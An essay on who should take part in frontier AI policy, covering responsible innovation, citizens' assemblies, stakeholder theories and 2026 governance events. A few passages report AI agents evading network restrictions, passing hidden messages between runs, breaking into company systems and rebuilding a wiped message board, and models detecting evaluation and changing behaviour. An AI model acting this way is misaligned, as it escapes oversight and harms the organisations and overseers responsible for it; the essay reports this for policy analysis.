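# Who should take part in frontier AI policy, and whether anyone should be excluded

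## Responsible innovation and the decisions at stake

Frontier AI policy consists of the decisions that companies and governments make about the most capable general-purpose AI models: what to build, how fast, how safely, and for whom. A small number of people make these decisions, which affect nearly everyone. Researchers, officials and campaigners disagree about who else should take part and whether anyone should be excluded.

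Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced one such decision on November 30, 2026. The company had put off training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), he wanted the time to improve security and alignment (making a model behave in line with human values and intentions), and he will extend the delay if he is not satisfied by January. No particular incident prompted the delay. In *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, the forum writer StanislavKrym (2026) quotes Amodei's explanation that the company had raised its standard for its next generation of models and did not yet meet it.

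A security researcher might think six weeks was far too short, while someone with an illness that better models could help cure, or an official who worries about China, might think it was too long. Each of them has an interest in the date, but Anthropic set it. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), the essay that carried the announcement, rejects the idea that building AI is a throw of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. Amodei argues that the size of the risk depends on the choices of those who build AI and of the societies that govern it. If he is right, it is fair to ask who should make those choices.

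"Frontier AI" here means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, together with the companies, or "labs", that build them. The blog post Making Science Public's *Frontier AI* (2023) traces the phrase to 2018, when a Chinese science minister and a computing magazine, among others, used it for advanced research with no suggestion of danger. In July 2023, Markus Anderljung and many co-authors, some of them at OpenAI, defined frontier models as highly capable models whose dangerous abilities could severely threaten public safety. The British government adopted nearly the same definition that September, shortly before it hosted an international summit on AI safety. Jack Stilgoe, a scholar of responsible innovation, complained that ministers had let the industry set the summit's agenda and that the risks under discussion were "mostly imaginary". He also mistakenly credited OpenAI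 with coining the term, which others had used in 2018. His description of the risks became harder to defend by late 2026, when ABC News could point to models that had appeared to evade human instructions. But his complaint about the agenda still holds, because whoever defines a subject helps decide who counts as an expert on it.

The delay concerned the pace of development, but companies and governments also decide how much risk is acceptable. Amodei wants laws that would block the training or deployment of models past certain capability thresholds unless safety has improved to match, and somebody would have to choose those thresholds. Another decision is whether to release a model, which can be hard to undo. Brundage (2019) recounts in *Responsible Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that when OpenAI released the largest version of its language model GPT-2 in November 2019, a public website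 was running it in less than an hour. Someone must also decide which uses to permit, such as whether a customer may use a model to change people's minds. Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2024) use rules on persuasion as their running example in *Democratic AI is Possible*. Labs also decide which values to train into a model, often by writing a specification of how it should behave, and the writers have to trade liberty against safety and take a position on sensitive cultural questions. Engineers can estimate how likely a model is to help a thief, but they can't determine by measurement what likelihood is acceptable.

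### The four dimensions

Responsible innovation is one account of how people should make decisions of this sort. It grew out of technology assessment, the ethics programme of the Human Genome Project, and the arguments over genetically modified crops and nanotechnology. Its advocates want the public involved "upstream", while a technology can still change direction. Brundage and many others draw on the version that Stilgoe, Richard Owen and Phil Macnaghten set out in *Developing a framework for responsible innovation* (2013). They defined it as looking after the future through "collective stewardship of science and innovation" today, with four dimensions: anticipation, reflexivity, inclusion and responsiveness.

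Anticipation means exploring several possible futures instead of relying on one forecast. Before settling on six weeks, Anthropic's staff would ask what the next model might be able to do, what happens if a rival trains its own in the meantime, and what follows if development keeps speeding up. Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a nonprofit that Anthropic had given access to its internal data, had just estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR attributed this pace in large part to the help of AI, and faster improvement gives safety work more to keep up with.

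Reflexivity means noticing one's own assumptions and treating them as assumptions. Amodei sets out several of his, including that stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and that Anthropic lowers the whole industry's risk by competing in it. He concedes that a leading company also accelerates the field. But it is hard to be reflexive alone. Anthropic had raised $81 billion by selling shares to the public eleven days before the announcement. People whose company depends on an assumption are badly placed to test it, so they need to involve someone who does not share it.

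That is already a reason for inclusion, which means bringing the views, preferences and interests of a wide range of people into the decision. METR's visit was a limited form of inclusion, because outsiders measured the company's speed at the company's invitation. To include people in the decision to delay, Anthropic would have had to ask them before November what standard the next model should meet and how long it was worth waiting.

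Responsiveness means changing course in response to what one has learned. The delay looks good by this measure, because the company judged its safeguards inadequate, held back a valuable product and made provision to extend the delay. But the company was responding to its own standard. A company can anticipate, reflect and respond with great care without including anyone outside it, so inclusion needs a separate argument.

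### Why include anyone?

Stirling (2012), in *Opening Up the Politics of Knowledge and Power in Bioscience*, distinguishes normative, substantive and instrumental reasons for public engagement. Roughly, these are that people have a right to take part, that their taking part improves the decision, and that it wins acceptance. A convener (the body that sets the question, chooses the participants and receives the result) would invite different people depending on which reason it acted on, yet advocates often offer all three at once, as though they supported the same thing.

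A convener may believe that people have a right to take part, whether or not their participation improves the decision. On this view, everyone with a stake should take part on equal terms, and nearly everyone alive has a stake in a frontier model. That is too many people to convene, so the convener must find representatives or draw names by lottery, as the organisers of citizens' assemblies do. Participants would not need to know how a neural network works, just as people don't need to know this to have the right to vote.

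Someone who wants better decisions will choose different participants. Stirling points out that the first warnings about ozone depletion, "mad cow" disease and hormone-disrupting chemicals came from outside formal risk assessment. He explains this by distinguishing four states of knowledge. Under risk, experts are confident about both the possible outcomes and their probabilities, so they can multiply one by the other. Under uncertainty, they have no firm basis for the probabilities. Under ambiguity, people disagree about what counts as harm. In the dispute over genetically modified crops, some people worried about human health and others about farmers' livelihoods or corporate control of seed. Under ignorance, the outcome that matters is one that nobody has thought of yet. Calculation comes close to settling a question only under risk, and even then someone has to decide how to weigh an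 injury to a child against an injury to an adult.

A new frontier model is not a case of risk in this narrow sense, because nobody has good statistics on how it will behave, who will try to steal it or what rivals will do. This convener therefore looks for people who know things that Anthropic's staff do not. They include security specialists, but also teachers, nurses or victims of fraud, who see what models do once they are in use. The group need not resemble the population, and a person who adds nothing new has no particular claim to be there.

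An instrumental convener already knows what outcome it wants and includes people to get it. It invites people who can obstruct it, such as legislators, investors and prominent critics, or, less creditably, people who are likely to agree. Stirling notes that a pressure group can also use engagement this way, to give voice to opposition. Owen, Macnaghten and Stilgoe (2012), in *Responsible research and innovation*, hold that responsible innovation must rest on substantive and normative reasons, not on winning acceptance. In practice, instrumental reasons are hard to do without. Ovadya and colleagues, who want companies to give up real power, tell them that democratic processes cost much less than reacting to regulation, a forced reorganisation under antitrust law or a fall in market value when the public loses trust. This is probably the argument that gets a board's attention, but it gives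 the board no reason to keep including people once the public has calmed down.

The three reasons for participation differ most in what they imply for people who are difficult to include. Suppose a woman believes the labs and the government have secretly agreed to hide what the models can do. If taking part is a right, she keeps her place because she is as affected as anyone. If the aim is a better decision, her place depends on what she knows and whether she will look at evidence. A convener who wants acceptance might be eager to include her because she is among those who trust the process least, or might want to keep her out of public view.

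### From being told to deciding

People who are included in a decision can have very different amounts of power over it. With its announcement, Anthropic informed the public of a decision it had already made. If it had consulted people, it would have asked for their opinions first and then done as it thought best. People deliberate when they hear evidence, exchange reasons and can change their minds. They decide when the result binds the company, whether or not it agrees.

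Deliberation does not really belong on the same scale as the others, because it concerns the quality of the process rather than how much power participants have. A company can shelve the advice of a group that deliberated for months, while voters in a referendum can decide a question they have barely discussed. Ovadya and colleagues grade the transfer of power from L0 to L5, modeled on the levels for self-driving cars. They assess the quality of the process separately, by asking whether the participants are representative and informed, whether they deliberate, and whether the process can withstand manipulation. The table applies their levels to the training delay.

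| Level | Power of the democratic process | What it would mean for the delay |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | None | Anthropic sets the date |
| L1 | Informs the company, which interprets the advice as it wishes | A public panel recommends conditions for starting, and Anthropic makes of them what it will |
| L2 | Specifies a decision that stands by default | The panel's conditions apply unless Anthropic amends or vetoes them under rules fixed beforehand |
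| L3 | Binds the company, so far as the decision is feasible and within the panel's remit | Training cannot start until Anthropic meets the conditions |
| L4 | Starts automatically when a given condition occurs, and binds | Every training run above a certain size triggers a panel |
| L5 | Governs the process itself, through a system of checks and balances | Democratic bodies also decide what size of run should trigger a panel, and how panels work |

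The real delay was an L0 decision. One company can work at several levels at once. Ovadya and colleagues imagine a lab that uses L2 for decisions about releasing a model and L4 for decisions about the model's specification. They don't think a higher level is always better. A panel that is ill-informed, unrepresentative or easy to manipulate does more damage when its decisions are final.

Stirling worries instead that organisers who press a group towards a single verdict can close down a question that is properly political. He would rather have participants map the alternatives and what each would imply. For the delay, the alternatives might be no wait, six weeks, or a halt until outside testers are satisfied. His advice suits public policy, where politicians who answer to voters make the choice afterwards, better than it suits a private company, which makes the choice itself unless a government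 steps in.

### An early assessment of AI governance

The founders of responsible innovation did not write with AI in mind, but others soon connected the two. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence saw a similarity between the 2013 definition and an open letter, drafted at a conference in Puerto Rico, that called for research on AI's benefits to society as well as its capabilities. The centre added that other fields had already tried this, with mixed results.

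Brundage went further and assessed AI governance as a whole against the four dimensions in his doctoral dissertation at Arizona State University. His committee approved it in 2018, and the final text covers the release of GPT-2. He found that work on the future of AI focused on technical trends and extreme outcomes and paid too little attention to subtler social effects. AI researchers tended to believe, wrongly, that their colleagues shared their forecasts. On responsiveness, he found little sign that the new discussion of ethics had changed researchers' daily work.

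Brundage compared how two exercises included the public. NASA, which had several options open for its work on asteroids, brought together a representative sample of lay people at two events and in an online discussion. The organisers carefully prepared introductory materials and had facilitators run the discussions. They also passed on experts' answers as anonymous text, so that participants would not defer to an expert's name or manner. The White House workshops on AI in 2016 were meant partly to engage the public, but they consisted largely of lectures followed by questions, and the speakers covered a fairly narrow range of opinion. Brundage had attended two of the workshops and helped to facilitate one of the NASA events, so his comparison is not an independent evaluation, but the large differences in design that he lists do not depend on his impressions.

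He also noticed that when people in AI talked about inclusion, they often meant the gender and racial make-up of their own field. He thought this a serious problem, but separate from whether affected communities have any direct input into design. He concluded that only "a tiny fraction of affected parties" had taken a serious part in discussions of governance, and he called for governance to be much more democratic. His own research did little to widen participation, as he more or less admits, because the methods he tried (scenario planning, expert elicitation and formal modelling) relied mainly on experts. He warned that if only a small group took up such tools, the benefits would go to that group.

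Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind have all since experimented with public input, so the finding is no longer quite true. But "affected parties" was never a very useful guide to whom to invite, because the technology affects almost everyone. Who has a claim to take part in decisions about frontier AI, and what, if anything, forfeits that claim? Popa and Blok, two scholars of responsible innovation, have raised the second question about people who hold conspiracy theories about science.

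## The view that experts, companies and governments should decide

One option is to leave these decisions to the experts, companies and governments that already make them. Hardly anyone defends this as a general principle, but many people defend part of it. They argue that outsiders would not understand the models, that politics is too slow, that some of the information is too dangerous to share, or that voters have already elected people to handle the matter. Together, these arguments make a serious case for keeping the decisions within a small group.

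One argument for leaving decisions to experts and companies is that AI models are hard to understand. President Trump made a version of it in September 2026, after meeting the heads of several large AI companies. According to Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, he told reporters that it was "very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models" because of their complexity, and he praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". He was talking about inspection, not public participation, but what is hard for an inspector is harder for someone without technical training. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, gives a better reason than complexity. Recent models can detect that someone is evaluating them and adjust their behaviour, so an overseer with full access to a model's weights (the numbers it learns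 in training) still can't be sure how it will act later. If people who study this full time can't always tell whether a model is safe, a public panel that meets for four weekends is unlikely to manage it. But this also weakens the case for deferring to specialists, which assumed that they could tell.

One argument for this view is that AI changes too quickly for public deliberation to keep up. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a full day to greet another tree. Four years earlier, he points out, models struggled to write a single sensible line of code, and they now write most of the big AI companies' software. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, told reporters that advances in the technology and a lack of consensus had made the proposals of the House's own AI task force obsolete.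 A citizens' panel that spent months recruiting and briefing its members could easily deliver its verdict on a model that nobody used any more. But Amodei still wants legislation, and his complaint is about slow institutions, including elected ones, so it is no stronger an argument for excluding the public than for excluding the Senate.

Some information is also dangerous in the wrong hands. Anthropic delayed its next model partly to improve the security around its weights. A panel asked whether the improvement was good enough would have to hear where the weak points were, and each additional member would be another person who might leak them. Xiyue (2026), in *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, is drawn to such assemblies but concedes that giving lay people what they need to diagnose a technical failure might create hazards. This is a good reason to withhold details,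 but not to withhold everything. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, propose that every consequential decision at a lab should leave a record whose existence is never secret, even if its contents are. The public would then at least know who had made the decision and whether anyone had challenged it.

Difficulty, speed and secrecy are reasons not to involve more people, but they don't explain what entitles the few to decide. That part of the argument rests on elections. Voters choose governments to settle complicated questions on their behalf and can remove a government that settles them badly, whereas they can't remove a campaign group or a panel drawn by lottery. On this view frontier AI already has democratic governance, or would have it if the legislature did its job. The labs often use the word "democratic" in roughly this sense. *Democratic Governance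 of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) annotates a blueprint of the same name that OpenAI published in June, which proposes a federal framework built partly on state laws. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposes "democratic coordination", meaning that companies in democratic countries should agree on common safety standards and limits, with government help where the law requires it. But Amodei doesn't oppose public participation. He writes in the same essay that "society must have a say in how this technology is used", and he lists time for public deliberation among the benefits of slowing down.

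These arguments favour different people. The argument from difficulty favours specialists, many of whom work for no lab. The argument from speed favours whoever can halt a training run immediately, which usually means the company, and that from secrecy favours people with security clearance. The argument from elections favours officials and gives a chief executive no claim to decide. So it matters which of these groups decides.

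### Who decided what in 2026

Between May and July, AI agents that OpenAI was training and testing got round network restrictions, passed messages between runs that should have been separate, and broke into parts of OpenAI's own systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On September 12, Dario Amodei cited the incident when he called for the industry to improve its models more slowly. He committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, an essay written with Audrey Tang, Landemore (2026) recounts that Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed within hours and made the same pledge, while Elon Musk replied, "Dario is right." Rosenbacke and colleagues report that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind approved of the direction but said that the details needed work.

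Four executives discussed in public how fast the whole field should move. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had also called on Washington to back an international slowdown, but neither they nor any government took part in the exchange. The exchange bound no one to slow down. The two pledges on evaluators were voluntary, though Anthropic has since begun to carry out its own. An agreement on pace would have needed legal protection that the companies lacked, and chatbot subscribers soon sued over the exchange itself, alleging an illegal agreement.

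The government entered on September 29 with the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI, and the one-page document itself has the title "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Trump signed it along with Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes its central premise, that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". Each company undertakes to set up four layers of control:

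1. Internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats.
2. An internal team that checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board that oversees the other three and receives their reports.

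One elected official and six executives signed the accord. No legislator, evaluator or representative of users signed it. Trump called it "morally binding", and Duball found no announced means of enforcing it. The accord leaves room for later laws, and both Amodei and Zuckerberg described it as only a start.

Some people defend this arrangement as good in itself, not just as a stopgap. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, calls the commitment in many ways a positive step and sees a path towards a standard for self-regulation, though he thinks other questions of governance remain unanswered.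 David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, went further, saying that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, as quoted by Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. That accurately describes the accord, in which the president used the authority of his office to confirm that the companies should decide.

Anthropic's delay in November involved still fewer people, since one company decided it. No law or contract held Anthropic to the delay, so it could have chosen a different length or no delay at all. Amodei considers six weeks a very substantial sacrifice because leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, written for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, Lifland (2026) calls the essay that announced the delay a step in the right direction. But he wants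 a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible, to make room for an international deal.

The small circle need not include any elected officials. LaCasse reported on December 4, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia had signed ten principles for the responsible development of AI. The Ditchley Foundation, a British nonprofit, drafted them after King Charles III invited stakeholders to a meeting at Dumfries House in Scotland. The principles may be excellent, but the argument that governments answer to voters does not support them, since neither the foundation nor the king is elected.

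### "We Must Act Now"

In July 2026 more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 17 Nobel laureates, signed a four-sentence statement titled "We Must Act Now". It warns that "AI may become radically more powerful" within a decade and could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, in far less time, with mass job losses among the risks. It says economists, policymakers and technology leaders "must act now" to understand the economics of the change and build the incentives, guardrails and institutions that would steer AI "in a direction that complements humans and benefits society".

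In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, Landemore agrees with all of this statement but objects to what it leaves out. Landemore, a political theorist at Yale and Oxford who works on citizens' assemblies, points out that it calls on three groups of leaders and mentions society only once, as a beneficiary. She finds the same problem in two widely read forecasts. She argues that "AI 2027" treats the public as a population that elites must protect, and that "Europe 2031" treats it at best as an audience for a plan that others have made.

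The statement doesn't show that the signatories want to keep the public out. Its four sentences leave out nearly everything, policymakers in a democracy are supposed to speak for voters, and some signatories may well support citizens' assemblies. Landemore's complaint is strongest against the phrase "benefits society". The statement assigns the same people to understand the economics of AI, which is work for economists, and to decide which direction benefits society, which is not. People disagree about whether a society with more wealth and less work would be better off, and a Nobel prize in economics doesn't qualify someone to settle that question.

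### Which jobs need expertise?

Xiyue distinguishes four tasks that people tend to group together as AI governance: stating what a society values and how much risk it will bear, diagnosing a technical incident, choosing an emergency response, and reviewing afterwards whether institutions acted legitimately. Xiyue argues that citizens' assemblies are suited to the first and last tasks, but should leave diagnosis to specialists. The events at OpenAI offer a way to check this argument.

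Diagnosis requires specialists. OpenAI's engineers noticed some of the unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand it until an audit in July. After the company rebuilt the service that the agents had been using and wiped their message board, the agents set up a new board within days of the tests restarting. Trained staff with access to the logs took two months to see the pattern, so lay people would have had little to offer. But the specialists don't all have to work for the lab. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the UN General Assembly established, published its own brief on the incident in September and warned that stopping this incident did not guarantee that people could keep control of more capable systems.

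An emergency response has to be fast, but people can settle much of it beforehand. Amodei fears that within six to twelve months a swarm of agents as misaligned as OpenAI's, but more capable, could take over the entire internet. Somebody would then have to decide within hours whether to shut down computers that hospitals and banks might depend on. No assembly could meet in time, but one could meet a year earlier and decide what officials may shut down, for how long, and whom they must tell. Rosenbacke and colleagues give the example of stock exchanges, which halt trading when prices move past a level fixed in advance, so that nobody has to choose the level in a panic. Experts have to say which limits are workable, since a rule that officials can't carry out is useless, but that doesn't mean experts should choose what to sacrifice first.

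Reviewing conduct takes specialists to reconstruct what happened, and then people to judge whether those in charge behaved acceptably. Courts ask untrained jurors to make that kind of judgment every day, often after hours of expert testimony. Rosenbacke and colleagues would have reviewers ask whether the decision-makers disclosed the evidence, stated the uncertainty, answered warnings in writing and left the critic alone. Someone without technical training could judge all of that from the file.

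The remaining task is stating values, where expertise matters more than Xiyue allows, even though it looks least necessary there. A group that asks for AI to be "safe and beneficial" hardly constrains anyone, because whoever turns the phrase into a test for a particular model will make the real choice. To say something useful, people need to know which options exist and the drawbacks of each. They will learn this from experts, who can influence the answer by choosing which options to present. So participants don't need to be experts themselves, but they do need expert advisers, preferably ones who disagree with each other.

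### The two halves of a risk threshold

A risk threshold shows how far one can separate the experts' part of a decision from everyone else's. Suppose a law bars labs from training a model if the chance of a disaster is too high. To apply it, someone must estimate the chance, and someone must decide what counts as too high.

In a simple case with invented numbers, a model would save 50 lives a year by speeding up medical research, but each year it would also have some chance, *p*, of helping to cause a disaster that kills 10,000 people. If a death in the disaster matters as much as a death from disease, training the model is worthwhile as long as *p* × 10,000 is less than 50, so *p* must be below 1 in 200. But many people would give the disaster more weight, because its victims did not choose the risk, some of them would never have benefited from the medicine, and a sudden catastrophe damages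 a society more than the same number of scattered deaths. If each death in the disaster counts ten times as much, the limit falls to 1 in 2,000.

| Estimated yearly chance of disaster | Equal weight (limit 1 in 200) | Tenfold weight (limit 1 in 2,000) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5,000 | Train | Train |
| 1 in 1,000 | Train | Wait |
| 1 in 100 | Wait | Wait |

In the top and bottom rows, the estimate leads people with quite different values to the same conclusion, so they can leave the decision to the experts. In the middle row, they agree on every fact but still reach opposite conclusions because they disagree about how to weigh one death against another. Knowing more about neural networks would not resolve that disagreement.

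Evan Hubinger, who leads work at Anthropic on testing whether its alignment methods hold up, put the risk that AI kills all humans within a decade above ten per cent. He is unusually well placed to make that estimate, but it is a personal judgment, and it doesn't settle whether to accept the risk. Hubinger stayed at the company, while Jacob Coxon, who had trained models there and at OpenAI, resigned in September and accused the labs of "gambling with our lives". The two may also disagree about the facts, but a colleague who shared Hubinger's estimate exactly could still have chosen to resign.

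Experts also disagree about the factual questions, so the choice of expert will often determine the answer. Amodei believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger if labs used it well. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and he doubts that a year or two would be enough to work out with high confidence how to align a superintelligent system.

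The separation is also imperfect because the estimate can include a value judgment. Suppose the evaluators' best guess is 1 in 1,000, but they can't rule out 1 in 100. A person who weighs all deaths equally would train the model if the first figure were right and wait if the second were. Choosing which figure to use in the rule therefore means choosing how cautious to be, and an evaluator who reports a single number has made that choice without saying so. Philosophers of science call this problem inductive risk. Experts can't remove it entirely, but they can report the whole range and let someone else decide how cautious to be.

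In practice, labs control a good deal of both the estimate of risk and the decision about how much risk is acceptable. Landemore and Tang observe that Anthropic and OpenAI would themselves engage the evaluators they have promised to admit, and would define the risk thresholds those evaluators use. They conclude that such evaluators can't reassure a rival company or government, and they propose a global citizens' assembly in response. Whether or not one accepts that proposal, better evaluators would improve the estimate, but the company would still decide how much risk other people should bear.

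### Can outsiders contest a decision?

Defenders of this view can answer that companies and officials may set thresholds as long as someone can hold them to account. Rost uses a three-part test of accountability from the political scientist Mark Bovens. Outsiders must be able to find out what the decision-maker did, a competent body must be able to demand a justification, and that body must be able to impose consequences.

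The US Food and Drug Administration's oversight of medical devices that use AI passes all three parts. The agency publishes summaries of its decisions and a database of harmful events, its advisory committees debate in public, and it can order a recall or withdraw a device from the market. Rost rates its accountability as strong. For the most capable general-purpose models, he finds that the mechanism in operation is the labs' voluntary commitments, which he considers the weakest institutional design of the six arrangements he compared. His ratings are one person's judgments, and he admits that his sample can't show whether oversight is weak because the models are so capable or because the institutions are immature, though the cause makes little difference to a person who wants to contest a decision today.

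The labs publish a great deal of information, but they choose what to disclose. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) quotes Amodei's September essay, which says of Anthropic's long reports on its models that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Embedded evaluators should help with that. As for justification, under the White House Accord the auditors and internal teams report to a committee of the company's own board, and no outside body can impose consequences. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, at most labs an outsider can currently ask, warn or publish, but cannot stop anything.

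The experts inside a lab may not be able to stop anything either. On the day of the accord, *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed staff warnings about security months before the company's agents began to break into outside systems. According to Duball's summary, company emails showed executives pressing for faster testing, which then went ahead without adequate security checks. If the report is right, OpenAI had staff who understood the danger and warned about it, but managers under commercial pressure made the decisions. That makes it harder to defend the present system as rule by experts.

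AI companies face considerable commercial pressure. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asks whether the industry should regulate itself at all, and notes that Amodei called for restraint while his company was winning the race and preparing to go public. Karpf is willing to suppose that Amodei's concern is genuine, but objects to entrusting one executive with so much power. He thinks regulation can change what the market rewards. A person can therefore reject company control entirely and still want officials, not the public, to take over.

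Elections could in principle supply the accountability that the accord lacks. But Trump opposes federal legislation and Congress is deadlocked, so voters currently have little influence over the labs. Citizens who dislike Anthropic's threshold can vote against the politicians who let Anthropic choose it. This gives them some real accountability, but it is weak because the same vote must also express their views on taxes, immigration and every other issue. Amodei's proposed legislation would strengthen it by requiring audits and limiting the speed of development. An agency modelled on the FDA, with the power to halt a training run and a threshold set by elected legislators, would strengthen it further. This is the best version of leaving decisions to experts, companies and governments, and most objections to self-regulation don't apply to it, but the United States does not yet have such an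 agency for frontier AI.

Outsiders can go to court. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and a law firm have filed a class action against OpenAI in San Francisco over the Hugging Face break-in. The plaintiffs allege that the break-in violated California's computer-fraud law and that OpenAI can't use its agents' autonomy as an excuse. A court can demand reasons and award damages, which is more than any evaluator can do. But it acts after the harm, and it hears only those who have found a lawyer and an organisation to bring the case.

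## The view that organised stakeholders and affected groups should take part

Another view is that trade unions, patients' groups, authors' societies and other bodies that could speak for affected people should help decide frontier AI policy. Few people can afford to sue an AI lab, but many belong to a body like these, which could take part before anyone has grounds to sue. Governments have long made labour and environmental rules this way. The participants already follow the subject, so they don't have to learn it from scratch, and a union official can accept a compromise on behalf of thousands of members, which someone speaking only for herself can't do.

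A stakeholder is a person or group that affects a decision or is affected by it. Companies are stakeholders too, and only they and the government signed the White House Accord. Since a frontier model affects nearly everyone, a convener inviting stakeholders needs some way to tell strong claims to take part from weak ones.

### Whose claim is strongest?

In 1997 the management scholars Ronald Mitchell, Bradley Agle and Donna Wood proposed a theory of stakeholder salience to explain which groups managers pay attention to. It is based on three attributes. A group has power if it can get the company to do something it otherwise wouldn't, legitimacy if people generally regard its claim as proper, and urgency if the claim matters a great deal to the group and can't wait. The more of these attributes managers see in a group, the more salient it is to them. As an example of urgency alone, Mitchell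 and his colleagues imagine a protester outside a chemical company with a sign blaming it for the coming end of the world, who irritates the managers but doesn't change what they do.

This theory describes what managers do and doesn't show that they are right to do it. After the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill in Alaska, local residents had a legitimate and urgent claim but little power, so they depended on stronger parties to press it. A convener who invites the most salient groups will give places to those who already have influence.

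The all-affected principle holds that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. In 2007, the political philosopher Robert Goodin argued that a convener can't choose the group by first working out whom the decision will affect, because that depends on what the group decides, which depends on who is in it. He therefore counted everyone whom any possible decision might affect. He concluded that the principle, taken strictly, would give virtually everyone in the world a vote on virtually everything.

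*Contesting the public interest in AI governance* (Cohen and Suzor, 2024) points out that the public affected by a general-purpose model has no fixed boundary and keeps expanding as new uses and effects emerge. An airport, by contrast, can list the households under a proposed flight path. Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey proposed in 2010 that people should have power in proportion to their stakes. Under that refinement, a translator whose trade is disappearing would have more say than someone who wants help planning a holiday. This is an improvement, but somebody has to measure the stakes, and people often disagree about how large they are for a new model.

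A rival principle gives a say only to those who are subject to a rule. Robert Dahl held that a democratic association should include the adults who must obey its binding decisions. The principle rests on the difference between being affected by a decision and having to obey it under threat of punishment. A new bakery may ruin the one next door, yet hardly anyone would give the established baker a vote on whether it opens.

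Suppose a lab wants to release a model that can do most of a bookkeeper's work and is also very good at finding security flaws in software. The law in the lab's home country requires a regulator to approve the release first. The table ranks seven groups under each approach. Three attributes make a group's salience high, two make it moderate and one makes it low. The entries are judgments, and a reasonable person could disagree with several of them.

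| Group | Salience to the lab's managers | Stake (all-affected principle) | Subject to the approval law? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's owners | High: power, legitimacy, urgency | Large, mostly money | Yes, through the company |
| Lab staff | High: power, legitimacy, urgency | Large: jobs, shares, conscience | Yes, through their employer |
| Competitors | Moderate: power, urgency | Moderate: lost sales | Yes, if they operate there |
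| Workers (bookkeepers) | Moderate: legitimacy, urgency | Large: their livelihood | Only as citizens |
| People whom criminals harm with the model | Low before release, moderate after | Very large | Only as citizens |
| Foreign publics | Low: legitimacy | Large in total | No |
| Future people | Low: legitimacy | Possibly the largest of all | Not yet |

The approaches disagree most about the people whom the model will harm. These people may have more at stake than anyone else, but before the release neither they nor anyone else knows who they are, so they can't press a claim. The principle of subjection helps them only if they are citizens. It gives no say to a foreign hospital that criminals break into with the model's help, which is hard to accept. The all-affected principle also has an awkward result, because it gives a claim to the lab's competitors, who may lose money from the release.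 The best rule is probably between the two, giving people a claim when a decision exposes them to a serious harm that they didn't choose and can't easily avoid. That would include the hospital and leave out the competitors, but it would still include a very large number of people.

### The European code of practice

The European Union has run one of the largest stakeholder processes on frontier AI. Its AI Act requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, but much of the detail is in a code of practice, which companies can sign to show they comply. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) attributes the Act's lack of detail to timing, since general-purpose AI entered the bill late and the provisions on it remained thin. Whoever wrote the code would therefore decide much of what legislators had left open.

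The AI Office, part of the European Commission, convened the process and called for participants on July 30, 2024. The Commission admitted only eligible stakeholders who signed up by August 25, so a small charity had less than four weeks, in the middle of the summer holidays, to notice the call. According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, nearly 1,000 participants joined the online opening on September 30, including model providers, businesses that build on their models, copyright holders, campaign groups and academics. A separate consultation drew more than 430 responses.

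The participants worked in four groups, on transparency and copyright, risk identification, technical safeguards, and companies' internal governance. The Commission had appointed thirteen independent experts to chair the groups and write the text. They planned three rounds of drafting, and in each, participants could comment at a meeting or in writing within two weeks.

Model providers also had their own workshops with the chairs. The European Commission justified this by calling them the "main addressees" of the code. This applied the principle of subjection, since those who would have to follow the rules got more time with the people writing them. In its call for participants, the Commission promised to be open about these discussions, for example by sending minutes to everyone in the process. The first workshop took place in October under the Chatham House rule, which lets people repeat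 what they heard but not say who said it.

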